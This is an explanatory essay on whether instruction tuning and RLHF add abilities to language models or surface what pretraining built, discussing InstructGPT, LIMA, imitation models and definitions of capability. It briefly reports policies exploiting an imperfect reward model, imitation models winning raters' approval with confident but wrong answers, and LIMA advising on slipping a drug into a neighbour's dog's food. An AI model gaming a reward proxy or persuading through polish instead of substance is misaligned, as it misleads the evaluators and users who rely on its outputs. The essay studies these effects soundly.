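# Do Instruction Tuning and RLHF Add Capability or Surface What Pretraining Learned?

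## Training stages, scaling and the question of credit

Developers build a large language model, a neural network that predicts text, in two broad phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word or word fragment from trillions of examples, mostly from the web. In post-training, developers adjust the same network on far less data so that it answers questions, follows instructions and works through problems. ChatGPT and similar products come out of this second phase.

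Researchers disagree about what the second phase of training does. Tuned models are much more useful than untuned ones, sometimes even than untuned models many times their size, which suggests that tuning adds ability. But tuning has usually taken much less time and compute than pretraining, and untuned models often already have the knowledge that tuned ones display. The dispute bears on a larger one about whether AI progress comes mainly from making models bigger and training them on more data.

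### From raw text to a base model

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Pretraining produces a base model, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook also known as the RLHF Book, describes as a next-token predictor trained on large-scale web text. The quantity that pretraining tries to make small, which the RLHF Book calls a negative log-likelihood loss, can be written for a text of $T$ tokens as

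$$L(\theta) = -\big(\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_T\big),$$

averaged over all the training texts. Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers, also called weights), and $p_t$ is the probability that the model, having read the tokens before position $t$, gave to the token that really came there. A token that got probability 1 costs nothing. One at 0.5 costs about 0.7, and one at 0.01 costs about 4.6. Training nudges $\theta$ to bring the average cost down.

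Nothing in this loss refers to users, questions or truth. The model learns whatever helps prediction, which includes quite a lot. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, describes the likely order of learning: letter frequencies, then words, then which words tend to occur together, and much later the sort of knowledge needed to predict that ice cream in a freezer will freeze rather than melt.

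Most developers now add a further stage, called mid-training, before they consider the base model finished. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly comes from an OpenAI job advertisement from mid-2024 and has no agreed definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as a phase that is between pretraining and post-training in size and mixes general text with more specialised material, often code, mathematics and text already formatted as instructions. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists similar aims and adds reasoning and the handling of long documents.

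Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates how the training stages compare in size, because its developers published every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 100 billion for mid-training and another 50 to 100 billion to extend the length of text the model can handle. They deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into the mid-training mix to prepare the model for later training. So "base model" no longer means a model that has seen only raw web text, which makes it harder to say where pretraining stops and tuning starts.

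### Demonstrations, preferences and checkable answers

Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but the model now trains on instructions paired with good responses. Later recipes built on the pattern set by InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned version of GPT-3. For that model, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained on roughly 13,000 prompts with written demonstrations (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples, most of them synthetic.

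Demonstrations give the model something to imitate. They don't tell it which of two decent answers is better, or what to avoid. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies that through comparisons. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt $x$, and each ranking of $K$ responses yields $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs with a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score $r_\phi(x,y)$ by minimising

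$$\text{loss}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer the first response. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. The loss is small when the reward model scores the response people preferred well above the other. The fraction in front divides by the number of pairs from one prompt, so that a long ranking doesn't outweigh a short one. The resulting score is a rough proxy for human preference. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on rankings from held-out labelers, the models picked the preferred response about 70% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

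Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, written $\pi$ and called the policy, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log\pi(x)\right].$$

The first term rewards the policy for responses that the reward model scores highly. The second penalizes it for drifting from $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, the instruction-tuned model it started from. If the policy has become ten times as likely as $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ to give some response, the logarithm is about 2.3 and the penalty is about $2.3\beta$. Averaged over the policy's own responses, this logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Without the penalty, the policy tends to find responses that score well but aren't good, since the reward model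 is only a proxy. The last term is the pretraining objective again, with weight $\gamma$. Ouyang and colleagues added it because plain RLHF had made the model worse at some older benchmarks, including reading comprehension.

The drift penalty matters for the question of credit. When $\gamma$ is zero, the objective has an exact best solution, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $\exp(r_\phi/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. In theory, then, RLHF only reweights responses that the starting model could already give. This only partly settles the question, because a language model gives some tiny probability to practically every string of tokens, so "could already give" rules out almost nothing. With a small $\beta$, the reweighting can make a response that practically never appeared appear nearly always.

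The newest of the main methods is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that Lambert's group coined for Tülu 3. A program replaces the reward model and checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, made the method famous. Recipes now combine these methods. Olmo 3, for example, uses instruction tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and then RLVR.

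For the largest InstructGPT model, instruction tuning used 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second) and the RLHF run used 60, together under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. For R1, the RLHF Book puts reinforcement learning at 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, base training took about 47 days and post-training about 9, although Ettinger and colleagues count elapsed time, and their post-training days include repeated runs to find good settings. The share is rising. For a later version of the same Olmo model, the reinforcement learning stage alone took four weeks on 200 GPUs. Arguments that rely on tuning using little compute are therefore weaker now than they were in 2022.

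### One prompt, two models

A single prompt shows the difference in behaviour between a base model and a tuned one. The RLHF Book prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, adds that Jeb Bush was governor of Florida, and mentions John McCain's later defeat. It then moves on to an executive order on faith-based organisations, plant breeders' rights, and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned version of the same model, replies that George W. Bush was president in 2006, gives the dates of his two terms, and stops.

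Both models produced the right name. The base model continued the prompt as if it were the opening of a web page. Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT project, explained GPT-3's behavior the same way in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said that GPT-3, when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might go into gravity, relativity and the Big Bang because it is predicting the pattern of a random web page.

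Other cases are less clear. Ouyang and colleagues showed GPT-3 a short program and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and chose none of them, while InstructGPT explained the list in a paragraph, though not quite correctly. The researchers had picked the prompt to illustrate this contrast, and they note that GPT-3 answers the question about half the time. The base model therefore had some ability here, and tuning made an answer much more dependable, but it is not obvious whether that counts as a change in style or in capability.

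### What the gains mean for scaling

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that capability comes from scale, meaning more compute (the total arithmetic done in training), more data and more parameters. In its strong form, scale is enough. *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes this form as the view that, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will follow. In the weak form, scale is necessary and accounts for most of the capability, but other ingredients may be needed too.

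Writers use the labels "weak" and "strong" differently. The same essay uses "weak" for a view it attributes to DeepMind, that compute is mainly a tool for finding the right algorithms. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, use "weak" for the claim that a model's loss falls as a power law in compute, and "strong" for the claim that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. The exponents they report for early scaling laws range from 0.07 to 0.35. At 0.07, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 15%. They argue that only the power law is falsifiable, since nobody says in advance which abilities will appear. The phrase "most of the work" has a similar problem, because it means little until someone says how to measure the work.

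Tuning is a useful test because it changes behaviour a great deal while holding scale nearly fixed. The number of parameters stays the same, and compute often rises by only a few per cent. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so something other than size must explain the preference, since GPT-3 is over a hundred times larger. At face value, this is strong evidence against the strong form. It is also a problem for the weak form if tuning accounts for a large share of the total gain. Defenders of either form can reply that tuning only brought out what pretraining had built.

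The gains from tuning can be read in two ways. Tuning may add a skill or procedure that the base model lacked, or it may bring out more reliably a capability that the base model already had in some sense. Many sources call the second elicitation. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) took this second view early, describing the process as one that "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do. It argued that tuning had limited room to teach anything new because it used less than 2% of pretraining's compute and data. This is suggestive at best, since a small amount of the right training can matter a great deal.

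Zhou, Liu and colleagues gave the second reading its best-known statement in *LIMA* (2023). Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that tuning mostly teaches format and style. Lambert accepts the general picture but rejects the word "superficial". In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he compares a base model to the chassis and engine with which a Formula 1 team starts the year. He says the best teams gain more from improvements during the season than from a new chassis. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose benchmark average rose from 35 to 48 after its developers reworked the later training and left most of the pretraining unchanged. That result fits the rival reading equally well, because the average would rise whether the model had learned new skills or become more reliable at using existing ones.

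Lambert also gives the case against his own view. Some fine-tuning datasets are enormous, and one for mathematics kept improving models up to 14.3 million examples, which looks more like teaching than surfacing. He answers that most of the gain came early in that training. He grants that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and thinks it is often safer to assume that the model was exposed to it in pretraining. This is a sensible working rule for engineers, but it is too generous to pretraining as a way to assign credit. Almost nothing can be proven absent from trillions of tokens of text, so the assumption can be made to fit nearly any result.

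The surfaced reading needs a definition of "already there" that a capability could fail to meet. Four are in use:

- **Teachable from few examples.** A small set of demonstrations is enough to make the base model show the capability.
- **Obtainable by prompting.** The base model shows it when given suitable instructions or examples, with no change to its weights.
- **Reachable with little added information.** A short program that can call on the base model performs the task well.
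- **Found by repeated sampling.** The base model produces a correct answer at least once in many attempts.

A capability can meet one definition and fail another. For example, if a model produces a correct proof once in ten thousand samples, the capability is already present under the last definition, but a user who asks once will almost certainly not see the proof.

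## What the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT result compared

In 2022, labelers preferred the outputs of a tuned 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Both models are long obsolete, but later comparisons of small tuned models with large ones are hard to interpret for the same reasons, and they usually have fewer controls.

### How the comparison worked

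Besides the roughly 13,000 prompts with written demonstrations, Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 with ranked responses to train the reward model and 31,000 without human labels as inputs for reinforcement learning. The contractors wrote the first prompts themselves because customers of plain GPT-3 seldom submitted instructions. Most of the rest came from customers trying early versions of InstructGPT on a web page OpenAI provided for experiments. These customers mostly wanted open-ended writing, with generation and brainstorming making up about 57% of the prompts. Classification and question answering, which are standard tasks in academic benchmarks, made up about 18%.

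The researchers tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion (1.3B), 6 billion (6B) and 175 billion (175B) parameters. They tested them on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. They mainly measured how often labelers preferred each model's response to that of the 175B model with instruction tuning only. Plain GPT-3 did worst. GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, which places worked examples before the customer's instruction, did better. Instruction-tuned models did better still, and models trained with RLHF did best. The 1.3B InstructGPT scored higher than the 175B GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt.

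In direct comparisons of the largest models, labelers also preferred the 175B InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time, and to few-shot GPT-3 71 ± 4% of the time. The few-shot prompt came from a contest in which two of the researchers each spent only an hour looking for good prefixes. The winner was the prefix that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model.

Two hours' work on a prompt for GPT-3 reduced the preference for InstructGPT from 85% to 71%, a large drop for so little effort. The reward model's formula converts a preference rate into a gap between two scores, about 1.7 for 85% and 0.9 for 71%. By that measure, the prompt closed roughly half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT without changing any weights. The conversion is crude, since real preferences may not follow the formula, but it is hard to attribute that half of the gap to anything the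 model learned in tuning.

Two obvious concerns about the experiment turn out to be minor. Customers had written the test prompts for InstructGPT, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results hardly changed when the researchers repeated the test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Labelers who had produced none of the training data also preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had produced it. However, the researchers used one 6B reward model for policies of every size. The 1.3B model therefore learned from the scores of a separately pretrained network more than four times as large, so its success draws on somewhat more pretraining than its parameter count suggests.

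Ouyang and colleagues also tuned the 175B GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks, such as classification and question answering, rewritten as instructions. They used roughly a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, and the FLAN and T0 models performed about the same as GPT-3 with a good prompt. All of these models started from the same base, and the FLAN and T0 models were tuned on many times more examples than InstructGPT. InstructGPT's advantage came from training on the kinds of requests OpenAI's customers made, with the kinds of responses OpenAI's labelers liked.

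Tuning took less than 2% as much compute as pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that RLHF did more to make models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size, and that tuning was the better investment, "at least for our customers' natural language task distribution". A compute-equivalent gain calculated from this result, meaning the amount of extra pretraining that would produce the same improvement, applies only to the prompts and judges used in the study.

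### What got worse

The models rank differently on benchmarks with fixed answers. The scores below are for prompts without worked examples. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. In SQuADv2, it answers questions about a passage that may not contain the answer, and in DROP, it answers questions that need some counting or arithmetic over a passage. The "RLHF only" column shows the version trained without the extra pretraining updates used for InstructGPT.

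| Benchmark | GPT-3 1.3B | InstructGPT 1.3B | GPT-3 175B | RLHF only 175B | InstructGPT 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 54.9 | 55.2 | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 52.0 | 45.5 | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 17.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 30.7 | 25.8 | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT model to the 175B GPT-3, but it does far worse than GPT-3 on all four measures. On three of them, it also does worse than the untuned 1.3B model. These results alone would not suggest that tuning had made the model more useful.

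Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax. Mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning recovered much of it, and the 175B model ended up ahead of GPT-3 on HellaSwag. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model was much less effective, and raising it to 100 times its default on the 1.3B model still did not undo the losses.

Without worked examples in the prompt, the 175B InstructGPT scores 15.2 on the reading-comprehension benchmark DROP, compared with GPT-3's 27.5. With examples, InstructGPT scores 33.3 and GPT-3 scores 35.3, and the two are level at about 70 on SQuADv2. Most of the loss was therefore in what the model did by default, and a few examples repaired it. The version trained without pretraining updates lost something that examples could not restore, scoring only 52 on SQuADv2 and 28 on DROP even with them.

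The 1.3B model also disappoints on truthfulness. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 short questions that test whether a model repeats common human falsehoods. According to human raters, the larger RLHF models gave truthful and informative answers a little more often than GPT-3, but the 1.3B InstructGPT did slightly worse than the untuned model of its size. An automatic grader rated 29.7% of the tuned model's answers true, against 31.2% for the untuned model, and 28.5% both true and informative, against 19.3%. By that measure, the tuned model's answers were not true more often, but its true answers were usually informative. The human ratings deserve more weight because two of the benchmark's creators, Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, had pointed out to the InstructGPT team that the automatic scores overstated the gains from RLHF.

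### Ability, willingness and presentation

When a labeler picks one response over another, that single preference can reflect several different properties of a model. One is ability, meaning whether the model gets the task right when it attempts it. Another is willingness, which here means only how often the model attempts the task the user set. A third is presentation, which covers length, layout, tone and how much the response hedges.

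GPT-3 often failed at tasks it was able to do. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, the 175B GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. GPT-3's French was fine, but it had continued the prompt as a plausible web page, perhaps a list of school exercises. Ouyang and colleagues say that GPT-3 can perform such tasks in other languages and answer questions about code, but needs more careful prompting. Asked for the same story in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote it mostly in English, so tuning had made it attempt the task reliably but not always get it right.

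Presentation can help or hurt an answer. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, GPT-3 replied that the pumpkin is a strong magnet and will pull the cannonball in. InstructGPT replied that nobody can predict the outcome accurately, listed several factors, and only then said that the pumpkin might break. The researchers suspect that the model learned to hedge because they had instructed labelers to reward humility. InstructGPT's answer is better than GPT-3's, but it looks careful partly because of this learned habit.

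Philosophers have long worked on a related problem, because people also fail at things they are able to do. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt an old analysis of human ability, which says roughly that someone can do a thing if they would succeed if they tried. In their version, a model can do a task if there are some background conditions (a prompt, a way of sampling) under which, reliably across a range of cases, its output succeeds if the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task.

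The middle condition, which they call "trying", requires only a pattern that an evaluator can test, not will or intention. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it was adding, its answer should change when 23 is changed to 24, but not when "what is" is changed to "what is the sum of". A model told to output 57 for every question also gives the right answer, but it would still answer 57 after 23 is changed to 24, so its original answer is no evidence that it can add.

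Harding and Sharadin also require a model to succeed reliably at a task before it counts as able to do it. They imagine a model that picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any text, including a correct proof of anything provable, yet they hold that hardly any claim about its abilities is true. That is the right response to the worry that a base model "could already give" every response in the sense of assigning it a nonzero probability. It leaves open how reliable a model must be, and they accept that the threshold varies with the task.

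Leaving aside lucky successes, the definition splits a success rate into two factors:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}).$$

Suppose a large base model attempts a task in half of its responses and succeeds in 90% of those attempts, so users get what they asked for 45% of the time. A small tuned model attempts the task in 95% of its responses and succeeds in 60% of those attempts, so users get what they asked for 57% of the time. Users would be right to prefer the small model, even though it is much less capable. The headline InstructGPT result does not rule out this possibility.

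Evaluators have to choose what counts as success before they test anything, and that choice determines whether presentation is part of the ability being tested. A confident tone and a tidy list are part of it if success means that a labeler prefers the response, and aren't if success means a correct answer. Both are legitimate things to measure, but it is a mistake to measure preference and draw conclusions about correctness.

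One of the automatic evaluations in the InstructGPT work comes close to separating a model's tendency to do a task from its ability to do it. The task is to label a snippet of a film review as positive or negative, so guessing gets about half right. Without examples in the prompt, the 1.3B GPT-3 scored 59% and the 1.3B InstructGPT scored 81%. With examples, both scored 84%. Tuning therefore brought the small model close to the score that the untuned model reached with examples, but did not raise it further. A surfaced capability should produce this pattern, though this is only one easy task.

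Harding and Sharadin think RLHF generally works this way, changing how often a model tries to do something but, for most capabilities, not how often it succeeds when it tries. They give several reasons: RLHF makes few updates compared with earlier training, it penalises large shifts in the output distribution, a little further fine-tuning easily reverses it, and adversarial prompts get around it. These reasons come mostly from cases where developers want to suppress something, such as hate speech. They make a good argument that RLHF doesn't remove abilities, but a much weaker one that it doesn't add any, since a model might keep every old ability and gain some new ones. Only the small number of updates bears on whether RLHF adds abilities, and, like OpenAI's similar argument from compute, it is merely suggestive.

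Their advice on comparing models is more useful here. Different models need different prompts to do their best, so giving every model the same prompt is unfair, and an evaluator should look for the conditions that suit each one. Some benchmark designers disagree and hold prompts fixed, arguing that prompting is something users do. Their argument is reasonable when the question is how useful a model is. But 71% is a better measure than 85% of what GPT-3 was able to do, and it probably still understates GPT-3's ability, because little effort went into the prompt.

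### Summaries that people preferred

An earlier experiment mostly removes willingness to do the task as a factor in the comparison. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3-style models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The baselines had already had supervised training on this task, using summaries written by the people who posted. Other models then also went through RLHF, with a reward model trained on nearly 65,000 human comparisons.

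People preferred summaries from the 1.3B model with feedback training to the ones the posts' authors had written 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Both models had been trained to write summaries, so a difference in how often they attempted the task can't explain much of the gap.

Presentation explains some of the gap between feedback and supervised training. The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. Stiennon and colleagues calculate that length accounts for about a third of the gap for their 6.7B models. The reward model was also biased toward longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time.

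Two-thirds of the gap remains, and it seems to reflect more than polish. Labelers also scored the summaries for coverage, accuracy and coherence, and the feedback-trained models did better on all three, especially coverage. The 6.7B model earned a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for its supervised counterpart. It also did well on news articles, which its summarisation training had not included, and nearly matched a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

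So this is better evidence than InstructGPT that feedback can raise the quality of a model's attempts, but it doesn't show that the small model had become more able than the large one. The supervised models had learned to imitate summaries by ordinary Reddit users, including careless ones, and a perfect imitation of those summaries would be preferred to them only about half the time. A larger model trained this way gets better at imitating mediocre summaries. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison lacks a control because they could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations, so nobody knows how the supervised models would have done with better summaries to copy. Size also still mattered after tuning, since the 6.7B model trained with feedback clearly beat the 1.3B one.

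### Imitations that fooled the raters

A group at Berkeley found the opposite case, in which preference rose but ability apparently did not. Several developers had been training small open models on ChatGPT's outputs and claiming that the models nearly matched it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters this way, on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly conversations that users had posted online. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated around 70% of the best imitation model's outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

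This surprised the researchers, who then tested factual knowledge, coding and general problem solving. Broad imitation did not improve on the base model on any benchmark they tried, and it lowered some scores. More imitation data didn't help, but a larger base model did.

The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned base model also did so 13% of the time, the most heavily tuned imitator 81%, and a second sample from ChatGPT 83%. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the tone as authoritative in 57% of the base model's outputs and 98% of the imitator's. Asked how one family of reinforcement learning algorithms improves on another, the imitator produced an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT did, but every substantive statement was wrong. Crowd workers without the relevant expertise would have had trouble noticing the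 errors. The researchers had also left out coding prompts because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably, which removed one of the areas where a lack of ability is easiest to see.

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model's capabilities come mainly from pretraining and that a modest amount of fine-tuning teaches it to extract what it knows. Their own data complicate this conclusion. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13B base model scored 20 and ChatGPT scored 31. Fine-tuning the base model to imitate ChatGPT in general lowered its score to 15. But fine-tuning it on some 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had generated in the style of the test raised its score to 27, most of the way to ChatGPT's.

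Some of the fall to 15 and some of the rise to 27 may come from answer format, so the 6,000 examples didn't necessarily teach the model much knowledge. The test counts an answer as right only if it exactly matches the expected one. A model trained on tens of thousands of chatty conversations will tend to bury the right name in a paragraph, while a model trained on thousands of terse answers will give only the name. Gudibande and colleagues themselves suspect that conversational training data clashes with what the benchmarks require. Benchmarks are therefore not a pure measure of ability either, because they reward a different presentation from the one that raters like.

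The imitation result doesn't apply directly to InstructGPT. OpenAI's labelers had passed a screening test, received detailed instructions and been told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. They also reported that the tuned models attempted the right task and followed explicit constraints more often than GPT-3 did. On tasks such as summarising a given text, the tuned models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But those figures pool all three model sizes, so they can't show that the 1.3B model in particular was more accurate than the 175B GPT-3.

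### Newer small models that beat large ones

In the best recent examples, a program checks the answers, so judges' tastes play no part. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) describes VibeThinker-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that beat the much larger DeepSeek R1 on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems. Its developers put the cost at under $8,000 and attribute the result to their post-training, which encourages varied solutions first in supervised training and then in reinforcement learning.

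*How to Train Your Little Dragon* (2026) reports a more extreme result on a narrower task, writing scripts that make programs run faster on graphics processors. An 8B model was trained on records of a compiler's searches for good optimisations, then on the results of running its own scripts. Given an existing optimisation to improve, the model produced one that was correct and at least twice as fast in 59% of cases, compared with 17% for GPT-6 Astra, the best outside model on that measure. The other models tested included Opus 5 and an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Presentation in the ordinary sense cannot explain the difference, because a confident tone does not make a program run faster. Willingness in Harding and Sharadin's sense is harder to exclude, because a general model may do badly with an unfamiliar kind of script for reasons that a better prompt would fix.

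Neither comparison held pretraining data equal. The small models and their rivals came from different developers, with different pretraining mixtures and different later training. A small model might beat a larger general one solely because its pretraining or mid-training was rich in mathematics, and the win would then be partly due to pretraining. The 2022 experiment is better designed in this respect. Its small and large models came from the GPT-3 family, with the same architecture and pretraining on the same broad range of internet text, and it included tuned and untuned versions of every size, so a reader can compare small with large and tuned with untuned. The modern results have much cleaner measures of success, but without those comparisons they don't show how much of the success came from tuning.

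*VibeThinker-3B* (2026) describes a 3B successor to VibeThinker-1.5B. Its developers place the 3B model among first-tier reasoning systems in mathematics and coding, but find that it still clearly trails large general models on benchmarks that depend on broad knowledge. Tuning can evidently give a small model strong reasoning procedures, whether by teaching them or by bringing them out, while factual knowledge seems to depend much more on size.

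## LIMA and the argument from small training sets

Zhou and colleagues propose the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that models acquire knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining". On this view, tuning, which they call alignment, teaches a model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users", so that a helpful answer becomes the usual continuation of a question. If tuning only brings out what a pretrained model already has, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune it "sufficiently". Zhou and colleagues built the LIMA experiment on this prediction, which is easier to test than the hypothesis itself. They don't define "sufficiently", and much of the later dispute is about what it means.

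### A thousand examples

The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a Meta base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens. They used no reinforcement learning. Of the examples, 400 came from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. To be included, a Stack Exchange answer needed a score of at least 10 and a length between 1,200 and 4,096 characters, and it could not use the first person or refer to other answers. The prompts varied widely, but the responses kept to roughly one style, that of a helpful assistant.

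Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses with those of five other models on 300 test prompts, and could choose "neither is significantly better". GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard were commercial chatbots, tested as they were in April 2023. The fourth model, DaVinci003, was an OpenAI model tuned with RLHF. The researchers made the fifth, Alpaca 65B, by tuning the same LLaMA model on an existing set of 52,000 examples.

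| Rival | LIMA better (%) | Neither (%) | Rival better (%) | LIMA equal or better (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53 | 21 | 26 | 74 |
| DaVinci003 | 44 | 21 | 35 | 65 |
| Bard | 33 | 25 | 42 | 58 |
| Claude | 24 | 22 | 54 | 46 |
| GPT-4 | 18 | 25 | 57 | 43 |

Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's responses on their own merits. Half were excellent, and six failed to do what the prompt asked. Most of those prompts resembled some training example in format, so the researchers assembled 20 that did not. LIMA failed on four of these and gave excellent responses to nine. These rates are about the same as for the first 50, though 20 prompts is a small sample.

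The LIMA researchers tested which properties of the data mattered by tuning a 7B LLaMA model on different sets and having ChatGPT grade the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples in each set, filtered Stack Exchange data led to grades half a point higher than unfiltered data did. It also led to higher grades than wikiHow data, which has good answers but only how-to questions as prompts, although the two sites differ in other ways. Grades stayed flat as the researchers enlarged the Stack Exchange set up to sixteenfold.

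That plateau is the finding that bears most directly on the hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. The grading instructions reserved a 6 for responses that use headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and a 6 differed from a 5 mainly in organisation. Such grades will level off once a model has learned the layout, even if its answers are still becoming more accurate.

The results on conversation are more persuasive. All 1,000 training examples were single exchanges, and in 6 of 10 test conversations LIMA stopped following the request within three turns. Adding 30 example dialogues raised the share of excellent turns from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. In another trial, six examples with formatting requirements were enough for LIMA to write a marketing plan under the headings a user had specified, though none of the examples was a marketing plan.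 Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model how conversation works, and LLaMA's pretraining data presumably already contained a great many.

LIMA was less consistent on safety. Thirteen of its training examples showed a full or partial refusal, and it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and went on to discuss dosage. The answer has the format of good advice, but the small training set had not trained LIMA to withhold such answers reliably.

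### Do a few examples suffice?

The argument from this experiment to the hypothesis has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A small set of examples is enough to make a base model perform well.
2. A small set of examples cannot carry much knowledge or skill.
3. So the knowledge and skill came from pretraining.

Whether a small set is enough depends on what counts as performing well. *MetaAI*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that LIMA measured only preferences and ran no capability benchmarks. Commenters replied that benchmarks have faults too, such as test questions leaking into training data, and that this kind of tuning hardly changes scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The point about MMLU supports the critic's case for running benchmarks. Showing that 1,000 examples left MMLU scores unchanged while making the model far more useful would have been direct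 evidence for the hypothesis, and this evidence would have been easy to collect.

The essay also objects to counting ties in LIMA's favour. GPT-4 won outright three times as often as it lost, though "equal or better in 43% of cases" makes the two models sound close to parity. By the essay's estimate, which assumes that preferences follow a bell curve, judges forced to choose would have picked LIMA 29% of the time against GPT-4, 34% against Claude, 45% against Bard and 54% against DaVinci003. LIMA didn't test the other models on its 30 sensitive prompts, so nobody can say whether its 80% safety rate is good. The essay adds that RLHF exists to make harmful and false responses rare, and average preference on ordinary prompts doesn't measure that. One commenter thought this beside the point because eliminating bad responses was never part of the hypothesis. That seems right about the hypothesis,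 but a developer deciding whether 1,000 examples are enough also has to care about rare bad responses.

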